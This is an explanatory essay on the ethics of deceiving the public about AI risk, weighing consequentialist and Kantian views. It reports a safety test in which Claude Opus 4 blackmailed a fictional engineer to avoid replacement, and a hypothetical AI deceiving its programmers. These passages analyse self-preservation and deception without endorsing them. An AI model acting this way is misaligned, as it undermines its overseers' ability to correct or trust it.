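# Deception for a good cause: should people who fear AI catastrophe mislead the public?

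## What counts as deceiving people about AI risk for a good cause?

A noble lie is a falsehood that people in authority tell for what they believe is the public's good. Philosophers have argued about such lies since Plato, usually with rulers and doctors in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added a new case. Some people believe that advanced AI may kill everyone and that slowing its development would save lives. Is it acceptable for them to spread a misleading claim about AI if doing so would help slow that development?

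Many of those who hold this belief are rationalists, or got it from them. The rationalists are a community that formed around LessWrong, a web forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They try to reason accurately by putting probabilities on their beliefs, looking for their own biases and changing their minds in public. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Both groups worried about AI years before chatbots brought the subject to public attention.

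The worry starts with how engineers build AI systems. They train a system on enormous amounts of text and on examples of good behaviour, rather than writing its goals line by line. They then test what it does, but nobody can yet reliably tell from the trained system what it will aim at in situations the tests left out. Whatever its goal, a capable system would usually get further by staying switched on and by gaining money and influence, so a system with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction. If it were also much better than people at planning and persuasion, people might lose control of it permanently. Writers on the subject call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Rationalists' estimates of the risk range from a few per cent to near certainty, and critics doubt several steps of the argument.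 Anyone who sincerely accepts the argument faces the question of deception, whether or not the argument is sound.

For a long time, the favoured response to AI risk was technical work on making powerful AI safe before somebody built it. An early statement of the alternative was *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), in which the researcher Katja Grace complained that people worried about extinction had hardly considered trying to stop or delay dangerous AI. By slowing down she meant reducing the overall pace of progress, shifting effort from risky work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until there is good reason to think them safe. She collected the standard objections, which were that careful American companies would slow down and reckless rivals would win, that nobody could persuade enough of the world, and that a campaign would turn friends inside the AI companies into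 opponents. She answered the claim that technology cannot be held back by listing valuable technologies that societies have restrained for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, human cloning and strep A vaccines, whose human trials the American drug regulator banned from the 1970s to the 2000s. She was tentative about slowing AI, and her first guess at whether it was worth doing was "probably".

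Grace was not quite alone. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* appeared on LessWrong when, as its writer recalled a year later, most people thought slowing AI was impossible or undesirable. The writer also admitted to having written it in an emotional state.

Grace's list of methods is fairly mundane, and none of them requires misleading anyone. It includes persuading researchers and funders to stop, moving money to safer research, restricting the supply of computing power, writing opinion pieces, going on television and producing "compelling demos of risk". One such demo, which newspapers around the world reported in 2025, shows how easily a true finding turns into a false story.

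### Lies, misleading truths and indifference

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether it is true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is elsewhere, but the guards find him there. Under this definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true. An advocate who sincerely but wrongly predicts disaster by 2030 is mistaken but has not lied.

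Deception, the wider category, is intentionally causing a false belief by any means. One way to do this is to say something true but misleading, which philosophers also call a palter. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former partner Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went out with Valentino last night.

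Omission is harder to classify. On the traditional definition, a person cannot lie by staying silent but can still deceive. Philosophers dispute whether merely keeping someone ignorant is deception. Joseph Ellin counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion (*Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*). That seems the right place to draw the line, since every speaker leaves almost everything out. Selective emphasis raises a milder form of the same difficulty. An advocate with ten minutes must choose which facts to stress, and choosing the alarming ones is ordinary persuasion unless the advocate is trying to create an impression they know is false.

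The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit" distinguishes the liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it, from the bullshitter, who ignores it and says whatever serves his purpose. In an example from the encyclopedia, Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. Under a strict definition, Michael does not deceive her, because he did not believe that what he told her was false. He does deceive her under Thomas Carson's broader definition, which requires only that he did not believe it was true. Seana Shiffrin goes further and holds that people who assert without qualification something they are agnostic about are lying. An advocate who passes on a frightening figure about data centres' water use without caring whether it is right is in the same position as Michael.

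People disagree about what counts as a lie. Sissela Bok applied the word to any intentionally deceptive message that someone states, which would include Mary's reply, and some AI-risk advocates apply it even to hiding one's real beliefs. The narrower sense is more useful here because an advocate who rules out only lies in that sense could still deceive people in many other ways.

### The blackmail test, told four ways

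In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released a model named Claude Opus 4 with a long safety report, called a system card. The report describes one group of tests in which researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

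Two further facts from the system card affect how alarming this is. First, the model strongly preferred to plead for its survival by legitimate means when it could, such as by emailing the people making the decision. The researchers therefore designed the scenario so that its only options were blackmail or accepting replacement. Second, Anthropic described such extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models. This is consistent with the 84% figure, which is the rate in a scenario built to produce the behaviour, because "rare" is a judgment about the model's conduct across a far wider range of tests.

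Press accounts varied in how clearly they said that the scenario was fictional. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) told readers that the emails were fictional. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reads as a report of a real event, and the words "simulated" and "test" appear lower down. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, had a similar headline over a summary that mentioned a "fictional test". Urbain (2025) went furthest, writing in the AFP news agency's *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* that the model "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". The article explains that such behaviour appears only when researchers stress-test models with extreme scenarios, but it never mentions that the engineer and the affair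 were invented, and a reader can easily imagine a stress test involving a real engineer. It also quotes a researcher who insists, "We're not making anything up." He meant the models' behaviour, which was real, but a reader who doesn't know that the engineer was invented will think he meant the scenario too.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 815 American readers which suggests that vivid verbs matter less than one might think. Most participants read neutral articles about AI, either with human-like wording ("how they think") or without it. When results for the two technologies covered were combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the groups on twelve measures of opinion and was inconclusive on a thirteenth. A separate group of 97 read articles warning of catastrophe, and afterwards they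 rated AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming, but the second is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. The result was inconclusive on fear of losing control of AI, the measure closest to worry about extinction. The experiment did not test what happens when a writer leaves out that a scenario was fictional. Still, if content influences readers and style hardly does, the AFP story's omission of that fact probably affected readers more than the phrase "lashed back" did.

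An advocate who wanted to use the blackmail test could describe it in any of these ways:

| Wording | Kind |
|---|---|
| In a test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 invented emails about its coming replacement and about an affair of the engineer in charge. They left the model only two options, blackmail or acceptance. In one variant it tried blackmail in 84% of runs. | Full account |
| In a safety test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. | True, with selective emphasis and omission |
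| Anthropic's own safety report describes how Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid replacement. | Misleading truth, if the speaker wants listeners to picture a real engineer |
| Claude Opus 4 discovered a real engineer's affair and blackmailed him to stay switched on. | Outright falsehood, and a lie if the speaker knows better |

The second wording mentions the test and keeps the number, but it omits that the model's other options were closed off, so a listener will suppose that a model free to do anything chooses blackmail five times in six. Every word of the third is defensible, and the mention of Anthropic's report lends it authority, so it is the most useful of the four to someone who wants to mislead without being caught in a falsehood. Urbain's sentence falls between the third and the fourth. It is true as a summary of the fictional plot, but false as news,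 which is how people read it.

The fact that the victim was invented matters to the lesson that a model may resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown, though an advocate might answer that it is a detail and the lesson holds anyway. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later study of why this happened, suggests that the model took the prompt to be the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what its training text, including science fiction, had taught it to expect of an AI in such a story. Listeners may or may not find that explanation reassuring, but they cannot consider it if they think the engineer was real.

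A true claim can also become misleading as it goes out of date. By Anthropic's account, reported in heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, so "Claude blackmails people", in the present tense, now leaves out something important. A company spokesman who quoted only the perfect scores could also mislead people by omission, as the advocate does with the 84%. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained two models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

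### Error, intention and what is known

Suppose a woman reads the AFP story and repeats the fourth wording at a town meeting. Her listeners now believe something false, but she hasn't deceived them, because she believes it too. Urbain may not have deceived her either. Nothing suggests that he meant readers to believe in a real victim, and a reporter could write the same words by accident while condensing a long document into a sentence. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for both intentional and unintentional ones, so one can call the article misleading without accusing anybody. The woman's response to seeing the system card would show her attitude. If she drops the story, her error was sincere. If she keeps telling it as fact, she is now lying. If she shrugs and says it hardly matters whether the man existed, she is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

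Outsiders can rarely apply that test of character, so little is known about actual practice. Misleading claims about AI, both alarming and reassuring, circulate widely. It is unclear how many began with someone who knew better, since a false sentence looks the same whether it came from malice, haste or a misread headline. No AI-safety organisation appears to advocate lying to the public. The temptation advocates face is mostly of the second and third kinds in the table, where no single sentence is false.

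## Can a large enough danger justify lying?

The shortest argument for lying about AI comes from consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their outcomes. Suppose a false story about AI would frighten enough voters and legislators to slow development a little, and the delay would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. One ten-thousandth of the roughly 8 billion people alive today is 800,000, so the lie would save that many lives in expectation, meaning on average if people could take the same gamble many times. The harm on the other side is that some people would have a false belief about a chatbot.

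Most people already accept that lying can be right when far less is at stake. In the standard example, a murderer comes to the door and asks whether the friend he is hunting is in the house. The French writer Benjamin Constant used this case in 1797 to attack Immanuel Kant, who held that lying even to the murderer would be wrong. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, writes that nothing else Kant wrote has put students off his ethics as much as his published reply to Constant, and that interpreters call the reply "grotesque" and "morally perverse". Anyone who would lie to the murderer accepts that saving a life can outweigh the duty to be truthful. A defender of the AI lie will say that only the numbers remain to be argued over, and that 800,000 lives count for more than one.

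In Plato's *Republic* (414b–415d), Socrates proposes raising all the citizens of his ideal city on a "noble lie", a myth that they were born from the earth and that the god who made them mixed gold, silver or a baser metal into each, which fixes their class. *The Noble Lie* (McDavid, 2025) describes the myth as a tool for social harmony and for willing acceptance of a strict hierarchy. Only the rulers may use it, because they are philosophers who love truth and will use falsehood for good ends. Scholars disagree about how manipulative the scheme is. *The Ethics and Politics of the 'Noble Lie'* (Barney, 2022) rejects what it calls the closest thing to a standard interpretation, that the lie exists to manufacture consent among the city's moneymakers. Plato's text gives some support to such doubts, since Socrates hopes that the rulers themselves will come to believe the myth. On any reading,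 the permission to lie depends on the liar knowing what is good for the city. Plato's rulers gain that knowledge through decades of training, whereas AI campaigners have only an opinion about a disputed risk, as do the company executives who disagree with them.

### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, gave a more careful defence of occasional lying. Utilitarians are consequentialists who judge outcomes by how much happiness they contain. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick gave two utilitarian reasons against falsehood: it harms the people it misleads, and it weakens the confidence people ought to have in one another's word. Sometimes neither reason applies. If a nosy neighbour asks how a man voted in a secret ballot, misleading the neighbour may be useful, and if people stop believing what anybody says about their vote, the ballot only becomes more secret.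 But Sidgwick insisted that such an exception amounts to a new general rule, because whatever excuses this man excuses everyone in his position.

Sidgwick then considered people who would not want others to copy them. One traveller can safely cross a bridge that an army marching over it might break. In the same way, a society that depends on general honesty might gain from a few lies if nearly everyone else stays honest. He concluded that an act that would be wrong if done openly may conceivably be right if the agent can keep it secret. Although he published this opinion, he recognized that it implies utilitarians should keep the opinion itself fairly secret too.

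The philosopher Bernard Williams condemned the idea as "Government House utilitarianism", a morality for colonial administrators who think they know better than the people they govern. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer answered him and other critics in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). In the Polish version, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), they support each part of Sidgwick's claim with a case. In one, a general learns that a soldier with two small children has deserted, which carries life imprisonment. Only one or two trusted people know. The general moves the soldier to duties behind the front line and has the records destroyed. He could not defend this publicly, because other fathers would start deserting if they knew they would go unpunished, but the decision may still be right. The hardest case is a surgeon who could secretly kill one patient and save four others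 with his organs. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the killing would be right if perfect secrecy were guaranteed.

These cases support an AI advocate's deception less than they seem to. The general relies on one or two people to keep quiet, while a campaign has to put its claim before millions, including journalists and hostile experts, and hide that it is false for as long as the slowdown depends on it. Anyone who doubted the story of the blackmailed engineer could check Anthropic's system card. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also withdraw much of the surgeon's permission when they turn from the hypothetical to real doctors, who have weaknesses and lack perfect foreknowledge. They think it is probably better to tell real doctors, in private as well as in public, that they should never consider killing a patient who wants to live. Sidgwick thought that a conscientious person could very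 rarely be sure that approving such an exception would do no harm on the whole, and he worried about what concealment does to the agent's own habit of telling the truth.

A consequentialist can reply that these objections apply only to lies that are likely to be discovered. An advocate might make a false claim that nobody could check, make it only once, and never admit that it was false. That is possible, but the lie would still have to do some good, and whoever came up with the figure of 800,000 assumed that it would.

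### Running the calculation backwards

Nobody has measured the effect of a false story on the chance of extinction, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The 0.01 points is a supposition, and so is the direction of the change. A slowdown could make matters worse, for instance if reckless rivals won, as in one of the objections that Grace answered. Let *p* be the probability that the lie lowers the risk by 0.01 points, and suppose that otherwise it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved is then

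800,000 × (2*p* − 1).

With *p* at 0.6 this comes to 160,000. With *p* at 0.5 it is zero, and at 0.4 the lie costs 160,000 lives.

Someone who thinks that delaying AI is deadly can use the same calculation to reach the opposite conclusion. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would lead to treatments that prevented one in 75 of those deaths, having it a year earlier would save 800,000 people. A company executive who believed this could announce that engineers had solved the problem of controlling AI, knowing that they had not, and defend the lie with the same figure the campaigner used. Counting future generations strengthens the campaigner's case, because a year's delay in medicine would harm only that year's patients, whereas extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. But it doesn't help a campaigner who is unsure whether a slowdown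 raises or lowers the risk of extinction, because it increases the possible harm from a slowdown as much as the possible benefit.

The consequentialist has a good answer to part of this. Saving an expected 160,000 lives seems well worth a lie. Honest campaigning can backfire too, so if doubts about whether a campaign will help or do harm ruled out lying, they would rule out all activism. But other people can correct an honest campaign. Readers of Grace's essay who expected reckless rivals to win could say so and suggest a better plan. People who believe an invented story can't do this nearly as well, because they are reasoning about the wrong danger.

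Secrecy also gives each advocate's mistakes more influence. Suppose 100 advocates each decide alone whether to spread a lie that would do harm, and each independently has a 2% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them spreads it is about 87%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The usual remedy is to compare estimates before anyone acts, which is difficult when the plan only works if few people know about it.

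A common compromise between Kant and the consequentialist is to forbid lying unless the consequences of honesty would be very bad. Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, objects that this leaves people to decide for themselves how bad is bad enough. She adds that if very bad consequences justify breaking the rule, it is hard to say why slightly bad ones don't. The problem is worse when extinction is at stake, because almost any frightening falsehood about AI would pass. On the arithmetic above, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth eight lives, and plenty of people would lie to save eight lives. Consequentialists can refuse to act on such tiny numbers, arguing that estimates of them are mostly noise. But an advocate who says that a story will cut the risk by 0.01 points is guessing in much the same way.

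### The murderer at the door

Constant argued that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797) that truth is not a possession we can grant to one person and refuse to another. He conceded that the householder who lies does not wrong the murderer, but argued that the lie wrongs mankind in general. The liar does what he can to make people stop believing what others say, and all rights founded on contract depend on that belief.

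Kant also held liars responsible for whatever follows from their lies. Suppose the householder tells the murderer the friend is out, not knowing that the friend has in fact slipped out. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant thought one could justly accuse the householder of causing the death, but that a householder who told the truth would be blameless whatever happened.

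One lie to a murderer does very little damage to contracts, and a consequentialist will say that saving a life is worth that damage. Kant replies that the lie is wrong because it violates a principle, however little damage it does. He thought that a person who wants to consider exceptions before promising to speak truthfully is already a potential liar. This argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who is hiding a friend from the murderer.

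Still, parts of the essay fit AI advocacy better than they fit the householder's case. Kant was writing about statements that a person cannot avoid making, and the case is hard because the murderer demands a yes or a no. An AI advocate doesn't have to invent an incident and can always say something true or say nothing. Kant's chain of accidents seems far-fetched in the householder's case, but it is an ordinary risk in politics. If an advocate's lie slowed the careful companies and let a reckless one win, the advocate would have trouble denying responsibility.

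Korsgaard thinks the householder may lie, and she argues for this using one of Kant's own tests. On her reading, an action passes the test if it would still achieve its purpose even if everyone in the same circumstances did it. False promises to repay a loan fail, because lenders would stop believing them. Lies to the murderer pass, because he has hidden his purpose and supposes the householder doesn't know who he is, so he expects a truthful answer even in a world where everyone lies to murderers. By deceiving the householder, she says, he has put himself in "a morally unprotected position". Other philosophers disagree, including Alexander Pruss, who argues in *Kantian Maxims and Lying* that Kant's test does forbid such lies.

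### Does the excuse cover a public that has done no wrong?

Korsgaard compares lying to a liar with self-defence, in which one person resists another's methods. She points out that this does not justify deceiving people merely because their purposes seem bad. The public has not deceived anyone about its purposes. Most people have no plan to build dangerous AI, and those who want it soon can say so openly. An advocate who caught a company lying about its safety tests might have an excuse for deceiving the company, but not for deceiving its customers or the voters whom both sides are trying to win over.

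Korsgaard bases her account of what is wrong with deception on Kant's principle that people must treat one another as ends and never merely as means. She takes this to require that the other person could possibly agree to the way one is acting. Suppose a man borrows money by falsely promising to repay it next week. Even if the lender would have been happy for him to keep it for good, she cannot agree to what he is doing, because she doesn't know what it is. If she knew and gave him the money anyway, she would be giving him a present. By deceiving her, he has treated her reason merely as a means of getting cash.

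A voter whom an advocate deceives about AI is in the lender's position. She might support a two-year halt to AI training because she believes that a chatbot blackmailed a real engineer. If someone had told her about the invented emails and the argument that powerful systems may escape control, she might have supported the halt anyway. Or she might have asked how often models behave this way outside tests, or whether the halt would bind foreign companies, and preferred a law on independent testing. By deceiving her, the advocate made that decision for her. In Kant's ideal community, everyone who contributes to an end has a say in choosing it. Korsgaard calls this a democratic ideal, in which "poor judgment does not disqualify anyone for citizenship".

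On her reading, Kant objected to much more than false statements. He disapproved of any persuasion designed to distract listeners from the reasons they ought to use, including embellishing a story or emphasizing parts of it to be sure of the right reaction. On this view, an advocate who wants a voter to picture a real man deprives the voter of the same choice whether the advocate lies outright about the engineer or says, defensibly, that Anthropic's own report describes the blackmail.

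Her false belief also does practical harm. Governments will have to revise AI policy repeatedly as the systems change, and citizens who have been misled about the danger will press for the wrong revisions. A voter who thinks the problem is chatbots reading office email may be satisfied with a rule that stops chatbots from reading it.

A consequentialist will answer that death also takes away a person's autonomy, and that a voter who survives because of a lie has decades of choices ahead of her. Most people would also lie to an innocent child if the murderer waited in the street and sent the child to ask where his intended victim was. This is a strong reply, and it shows that the public's innocence is not enough to make lying to it wrong.

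The child is also not deciding anything about her own life, and the friend who benefits from the lie would surely approve of it. Advocates who mislead the public about AI, however, are deceiving the people they hope to save. The closer comparison is a doctor who lies to a competent patient for the patient's own good. Medical ethics was once more tolerant of such lies. De Lazari-Radek and Singer describe a Catholic textbook that allowed a nurse to tell a worried, feverish patient that his temperature was normal and silently add that it was normal for someone in his condition. Many people would now say that the patient is entitled to the facts, even if the nurse is right that they will upset him.

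Korsgaard allows an exception for emergencies. She thinks that in evil circumstances complete honesty can become a goal to work towards, much as a country that wants peace may have to fight a war under rules that keep peace possible. An advocate might claim that a race to build dangerous AI is such a circumstance. But her exception covers cases where living up to the ideal would make a person a tool of evil, as telling the truth would make the householder a tool of the murderer. An advocate who warns people honestly but fails to convince them has not helped the other side.

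### Could advocates announce the policy?

Liars tend to overrate the good their lies will do and overlook the harm, partly because they see the lie only from their own side. In her book *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok therefore proposed checking their excuses by asking whether they could justify the lie in public to reasonable people, including those in the position of the deceived. This publicity test does not require anyone to confess each deception in advance. Police who use unmarked cars deceive speeding drivers, but citizens can openly debate and approve the practice and still get caught by it. Bok thought that deceptive practices by a democratic government were justified only if the public could debate and consent to them beforehand.

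Kant had a related test, which Korsgaard applies to the murderer. A householder can announce to the whole town that he will say whatever it takes to protect people from murderers. His lie will still work, because the murderer assumes that the householder doesn't recognize him as one. But if an AI-safety group announced that it would invent incidents whenever it judged that doing so would lower the risk of extinction, its audience would know that the policy applied to them and would doubt every incident the group reported, including the real ones.

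Korsgaard doubts that it would help the deceiver if people agreed to such a policy, as a patient might ask her doctor to hide bad news. A patient who has told her doctor not to reveal a fatal illness cannot rely on the answer if she later asks whether she has one, and someone who has agreed to be lied to in general has little reason to trust the other person at all. Yudkowsky's own rule, that people should be honest about when they would lie, would also rule out keeping the policy secret.

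Sidgwick's defenders reject the publicity test itself. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that philosophers who build publicity into the definition of morality make the most important practical question, what a person ought to do, too narrow. *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) argues that the usual defences of the condition fail. On this view, if an advocate could not announce a lie, announcing it would be a mistake, but telling it might not be.

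Brad Hooker took the other side. As a rule-consequentialist, he judges acts by the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. He had called Sidgwick's proposal paternalistic and duplicitous, and thought it wrong even if it did the most good. In his reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, *Publicity in morality* (2010), he says that moral rules must be suitable for people to acknowledge openly, teach, and use to justify their behaviour to others. He also points out that if every act is judged directly by its results, so are blaming and punishing, and it could then be right to tell a lie and also right for everyone else to punish the liar.

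De Lazari-Radek and Singer are willing to accept conclusions of this kind. They argue that if Hooker rejects secret exceptions however much good they would do, his theory is no longer consequentialist. They may well be right, but they disagree with Hooker less in practice than in theory. Hooker reports that they see strong consequentialist reasons for openness and for avoiding secret morality in most circumstances. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, adds that they concede that rules should guide people's moral decisions. An advocate who agrees with them about what makes acts right could still use the publicity test to check a private judgment that a lie would do more good than harm. This check is useful when the campaigner and the executive each believe that their own lie is the rare exception.

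Defending secrecy in print can lead readers to doubt what the writer says elsewhere, as happened to Singer. He once argued that well-off people should give away far more than almost anyone does, and later promoted a target of roughly 10% of income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspected that Singer had not changed his mind and was misstating what utilitarianism requires to avoid putting people off. He found support in the 2010 paper, which describes a hypothetical public standard of 10% alongside a more demanding one for those who can meet it. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Caplan wrote that an interview with Singer had confirmed his explanation. Whether or not Caplan is right, a reader who knows the paper has a reason to wonder whether Singer means the 10%. Someone who publicly defended noble lies about AI would give listeners the same reason to wonder whether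 they meant their later warnings.

### Mill's narrow exception

John Stuart Mill faced the charge that utilitarians would excuse any convenient lie. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he admitted that a lie can often get someone out of a momentary embarrassment or secure something immediately useful, but he denied that this made lying expedient in the utilitarian sense. He argued that every departure from the truth makes what people say a little less trustworthy, and he considered this trustworthiness the main support of social well-being. The gain from a lie is usually immediate and easy to see, while the damage to trust is spread over many people and many years, so a liar who weighs the two is likely to misjudge the balance.

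Mill did allow exceptions. The main one was denying a fact when withholding it would save a person from great and undeserved harm and denial was the only way to withhold it. His examples were keeping information from a criminal and keeping bad news from someone dangerously ill. He wanted people to recognise the exceptions and, if possible, define their limits, so that people would not extend them to other cases.

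Human extinction counts as a great and undeserved harm, but the rest of Mill's exception fits AI advocacy badly. His liar conceals a fact from someone who would misuse it, whereas an advocate who invents an incident gives false evidence to people who have a decision to make. Lying is also not the only option, because advocates have true evidence and time to present it. They should therefore compare the lie with the best honest campaign they could run. If that campaign would cut the risk by 0.009 percentage points and the lie would cut it by 0.01, the lie adds 0.001 points, or 80,000 expected lives, minus the harm it causes.

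Mill was a consequentialist, so other consequentialists cannot dismiss his argument as a refusal to count lives. They can reply that trust, though valuable, matters less than everyone's survival. In the extreme case this is surely correct, and Mill's principles would justify a lie that was certain to prevent extinction and had no other effects. But any lie an advocate could actually tell would probably change the risk only slightly, and might raise it. People who discovered the lie would also be slower to believe the advocate's true warnings.

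## Why do rationalists value truthfulness for its own sake?

Yudkowsky was arguing against lying for the cause as early as 2008, in *Ethical Injunctions*, even though rationalists might seem the people most open to a useful lie. Many of them are consequentialists, they are used to weighing small changes in the probability of enormous outcomes, and some think AI is likely to kill everyone. People had advised Yudkowsky to lie about the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI rapidly improves itself, because he would then get more support. He wrote that they seemed to have "no idea of the risks".

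Rationalists who explain why they refuse to lie tend to conflate three claims: that truth is useful, that truth is good in itself, and that people should follow a rule against lying even when a lie looks useful. None of these implies the others. A con artist can agree that truth is useful, because he needs to know how much money his victims have, and still lie to them. An astronomer who loves truth for its own sake may lie about her age. Someone else may never lie because his religion forbids it, yet have little interest in learning what is true.

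### Wanting to know and being willing to tell

Yudkowsky's *Why Truth?* (2006) describes several motives for seeking the truth. He most admires curiosity, the wish to answer a question simply because it is interesting. Another motive is practical, since somebody who wants to build an aeroplane needs true beliefs about aerodynamics. He grants that this motive may seem impure, but it exposes mistakes better than curiosity does, because people whose aeroplane crashes learn that they got something wrong. Campfire tales of gods and heroes satisfied people's curiosity just as well as science does, and nobody noticed anything wrong with them.

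People can also seek truth because they think it is noble or a duty. Yudkowsky is wary of this motive, since people who treat rationality as a duty may mistake bad habits of thought for proper ones. His example is Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, who announces that the ship has a 2.234% chance of surviving, although it survives nine times out of ten. Someone like Spock can get the answer wrong and still protest that he followed the proper procedure. Yudkowsky also counts as moral the belief that everyone ought to seek truth because society benefits, though this is a practical argument applied to society as a whole.

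Academic philosophers make a similar distinction. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Values*, contrasts a traveller's practical interest in when the flight to Chicago leaves with a purely intellectual desire to make sense of the world. Some effective altruists care mainly about the practical kind. According to *Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow*, anyone who wants to change anything needs contact with reality, and without enough of it their actions might as well be random.

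None of this gives anyone a reason to tell the truth to other people. A campaigner could investigate AI risk with curiosity, reach accurate conclusions and then lie about them to newspapers. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams, the critic of "Government House utilitarianism", distinguished the virtue of Accuracy, which is the care people take to get their beliefs right, from the virtue of Sincerity, which is the disposition to say what they actually believe. When rationalists argue against lying, they mostly try to show that a person who wants Accuracy should have Sincerity too.

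### Why distrust a good reason to lie?

The best known of these arguments is evolutionary. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that some of our ancestors overthrew corrupt rulers, sincerely believing they were better people, then became corrupt themselves and left more descendants as a result. If so, humans have inherited a tendency to feel righteous about actions that happen to benefit them. Because this feeling arises whether or not an action would help anyone else, it is weak evidence that the action would. People can't detect the error by looking inward, because a biased conclusion feels like a plain fact about the world. Checking the reasoning helps less than people might hope, because they have to check it with the same brain. Yudkowsky calls this "running on corrupted hardware".

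His remedy is to identify the kinds of action that people often wrongly justify to themselves and adopt a rule against them. He words one such rule as a paradox: for the good of their tribe, people should not cheat to take power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He avoids the milder wording, in which cheating would only seem to benefit the tribe, because a would-be ruler will reply that in his case the benefit is real.

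A campaigner tempted to spread a false story about AI may stand to gain attention, donations and the pleasure of beating her opponents, as well as a lower risk of extinction. Suppose that 5% of the lies that tempt her would do more good than harm, and that she approves 90% of those, but her own interests also lead her to approve 30% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 tempting lies, she would approve 45 beneficial ones and 285 harmful ones, so she would be right about one time in seven when she concluded that a lie was justified. If she approved only 5% of the harmful lies, she would be right about half the time.

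These figures are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. Her conclusion is worth little if good lies are rare and her judgment is biased, but it may be worth a lot if either assumption is false. For example, lying may get the householder with a murderer at the door killed, so self-interest gives him a reason to betray his friend. His conclusion that he should lie is therefore much less suspicious than the campaigner's, and a person can consistently lie to the murderer but refuse to lie to voters.

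A consequentialist can object that the number of mistakes matters less than their size. In the example, lying whenever she approves would still do more good than harm overall if the average good lie did more than about six times as much good as the average bad lie did harm. In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky answers that some kinds of action are "black swan bets", which usually turn out well enough but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. Part of the harm she ought to count is therefore harm she has not thought of. This is a fair warning about lies, but a supporter of the lie can reply that AI development is also a black swan bet.

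Another weakness of the corrupted-judgement argument is that self-interest sometimes favours honesty. In a community that admires honesty, an advocate who refuses to lie wins approval and keeps a clear conscience, even if the refusal does some harm, so he too should suspect a conclusion that suits him so well. Showing that people go wrong more often by lying than by refusing to lie requires evidence about what has happened when people lied for good causes. *Ends Don't Justify Means* appeals to "historical statistics" about reasoning of this kind but doesn't provide any.

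### Could she simply correct for the bias?

A campaigner who accepts the argument might still try to avoid the rule. She knows that she is biased and that lies can go badly wrong, so she could lower her estimate of the benefit and lie only if the result is still positive. Yudkowsky anticipated this and thought it was exactly the kind of cleverness that people should fear. The correction also requires judgment, and a person who wants to lie will probably make it too small. He noticed that people who thought they had outgrown their ethics always argued for more lenient rules.

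Yudkowsky's model for the alternative is an unfinished AI that concludes it should deceive its programmers while they are still adjusting its goals. To the programmers, this conclusion is a sign that something has gone wrong with the goals. They would want the AI to shut down immediately, because if it stopped to consider whether to do so, it would use the same faulty goals to decide. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to build such a system, but he thought people could treat some of their own conclusions the same way, as symptoms of a mistake.

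The comparison is less helpful for people than for the AI. Programmers can inspect the AI after it shuts down, but a campaigner who distrusts her conclusion still has to act. A plan to lie is also awkward to show to anyone who might correct it. Yudkowsky's more practical advice is that people should decide before they are tempted whether they are wiser than their ethics.

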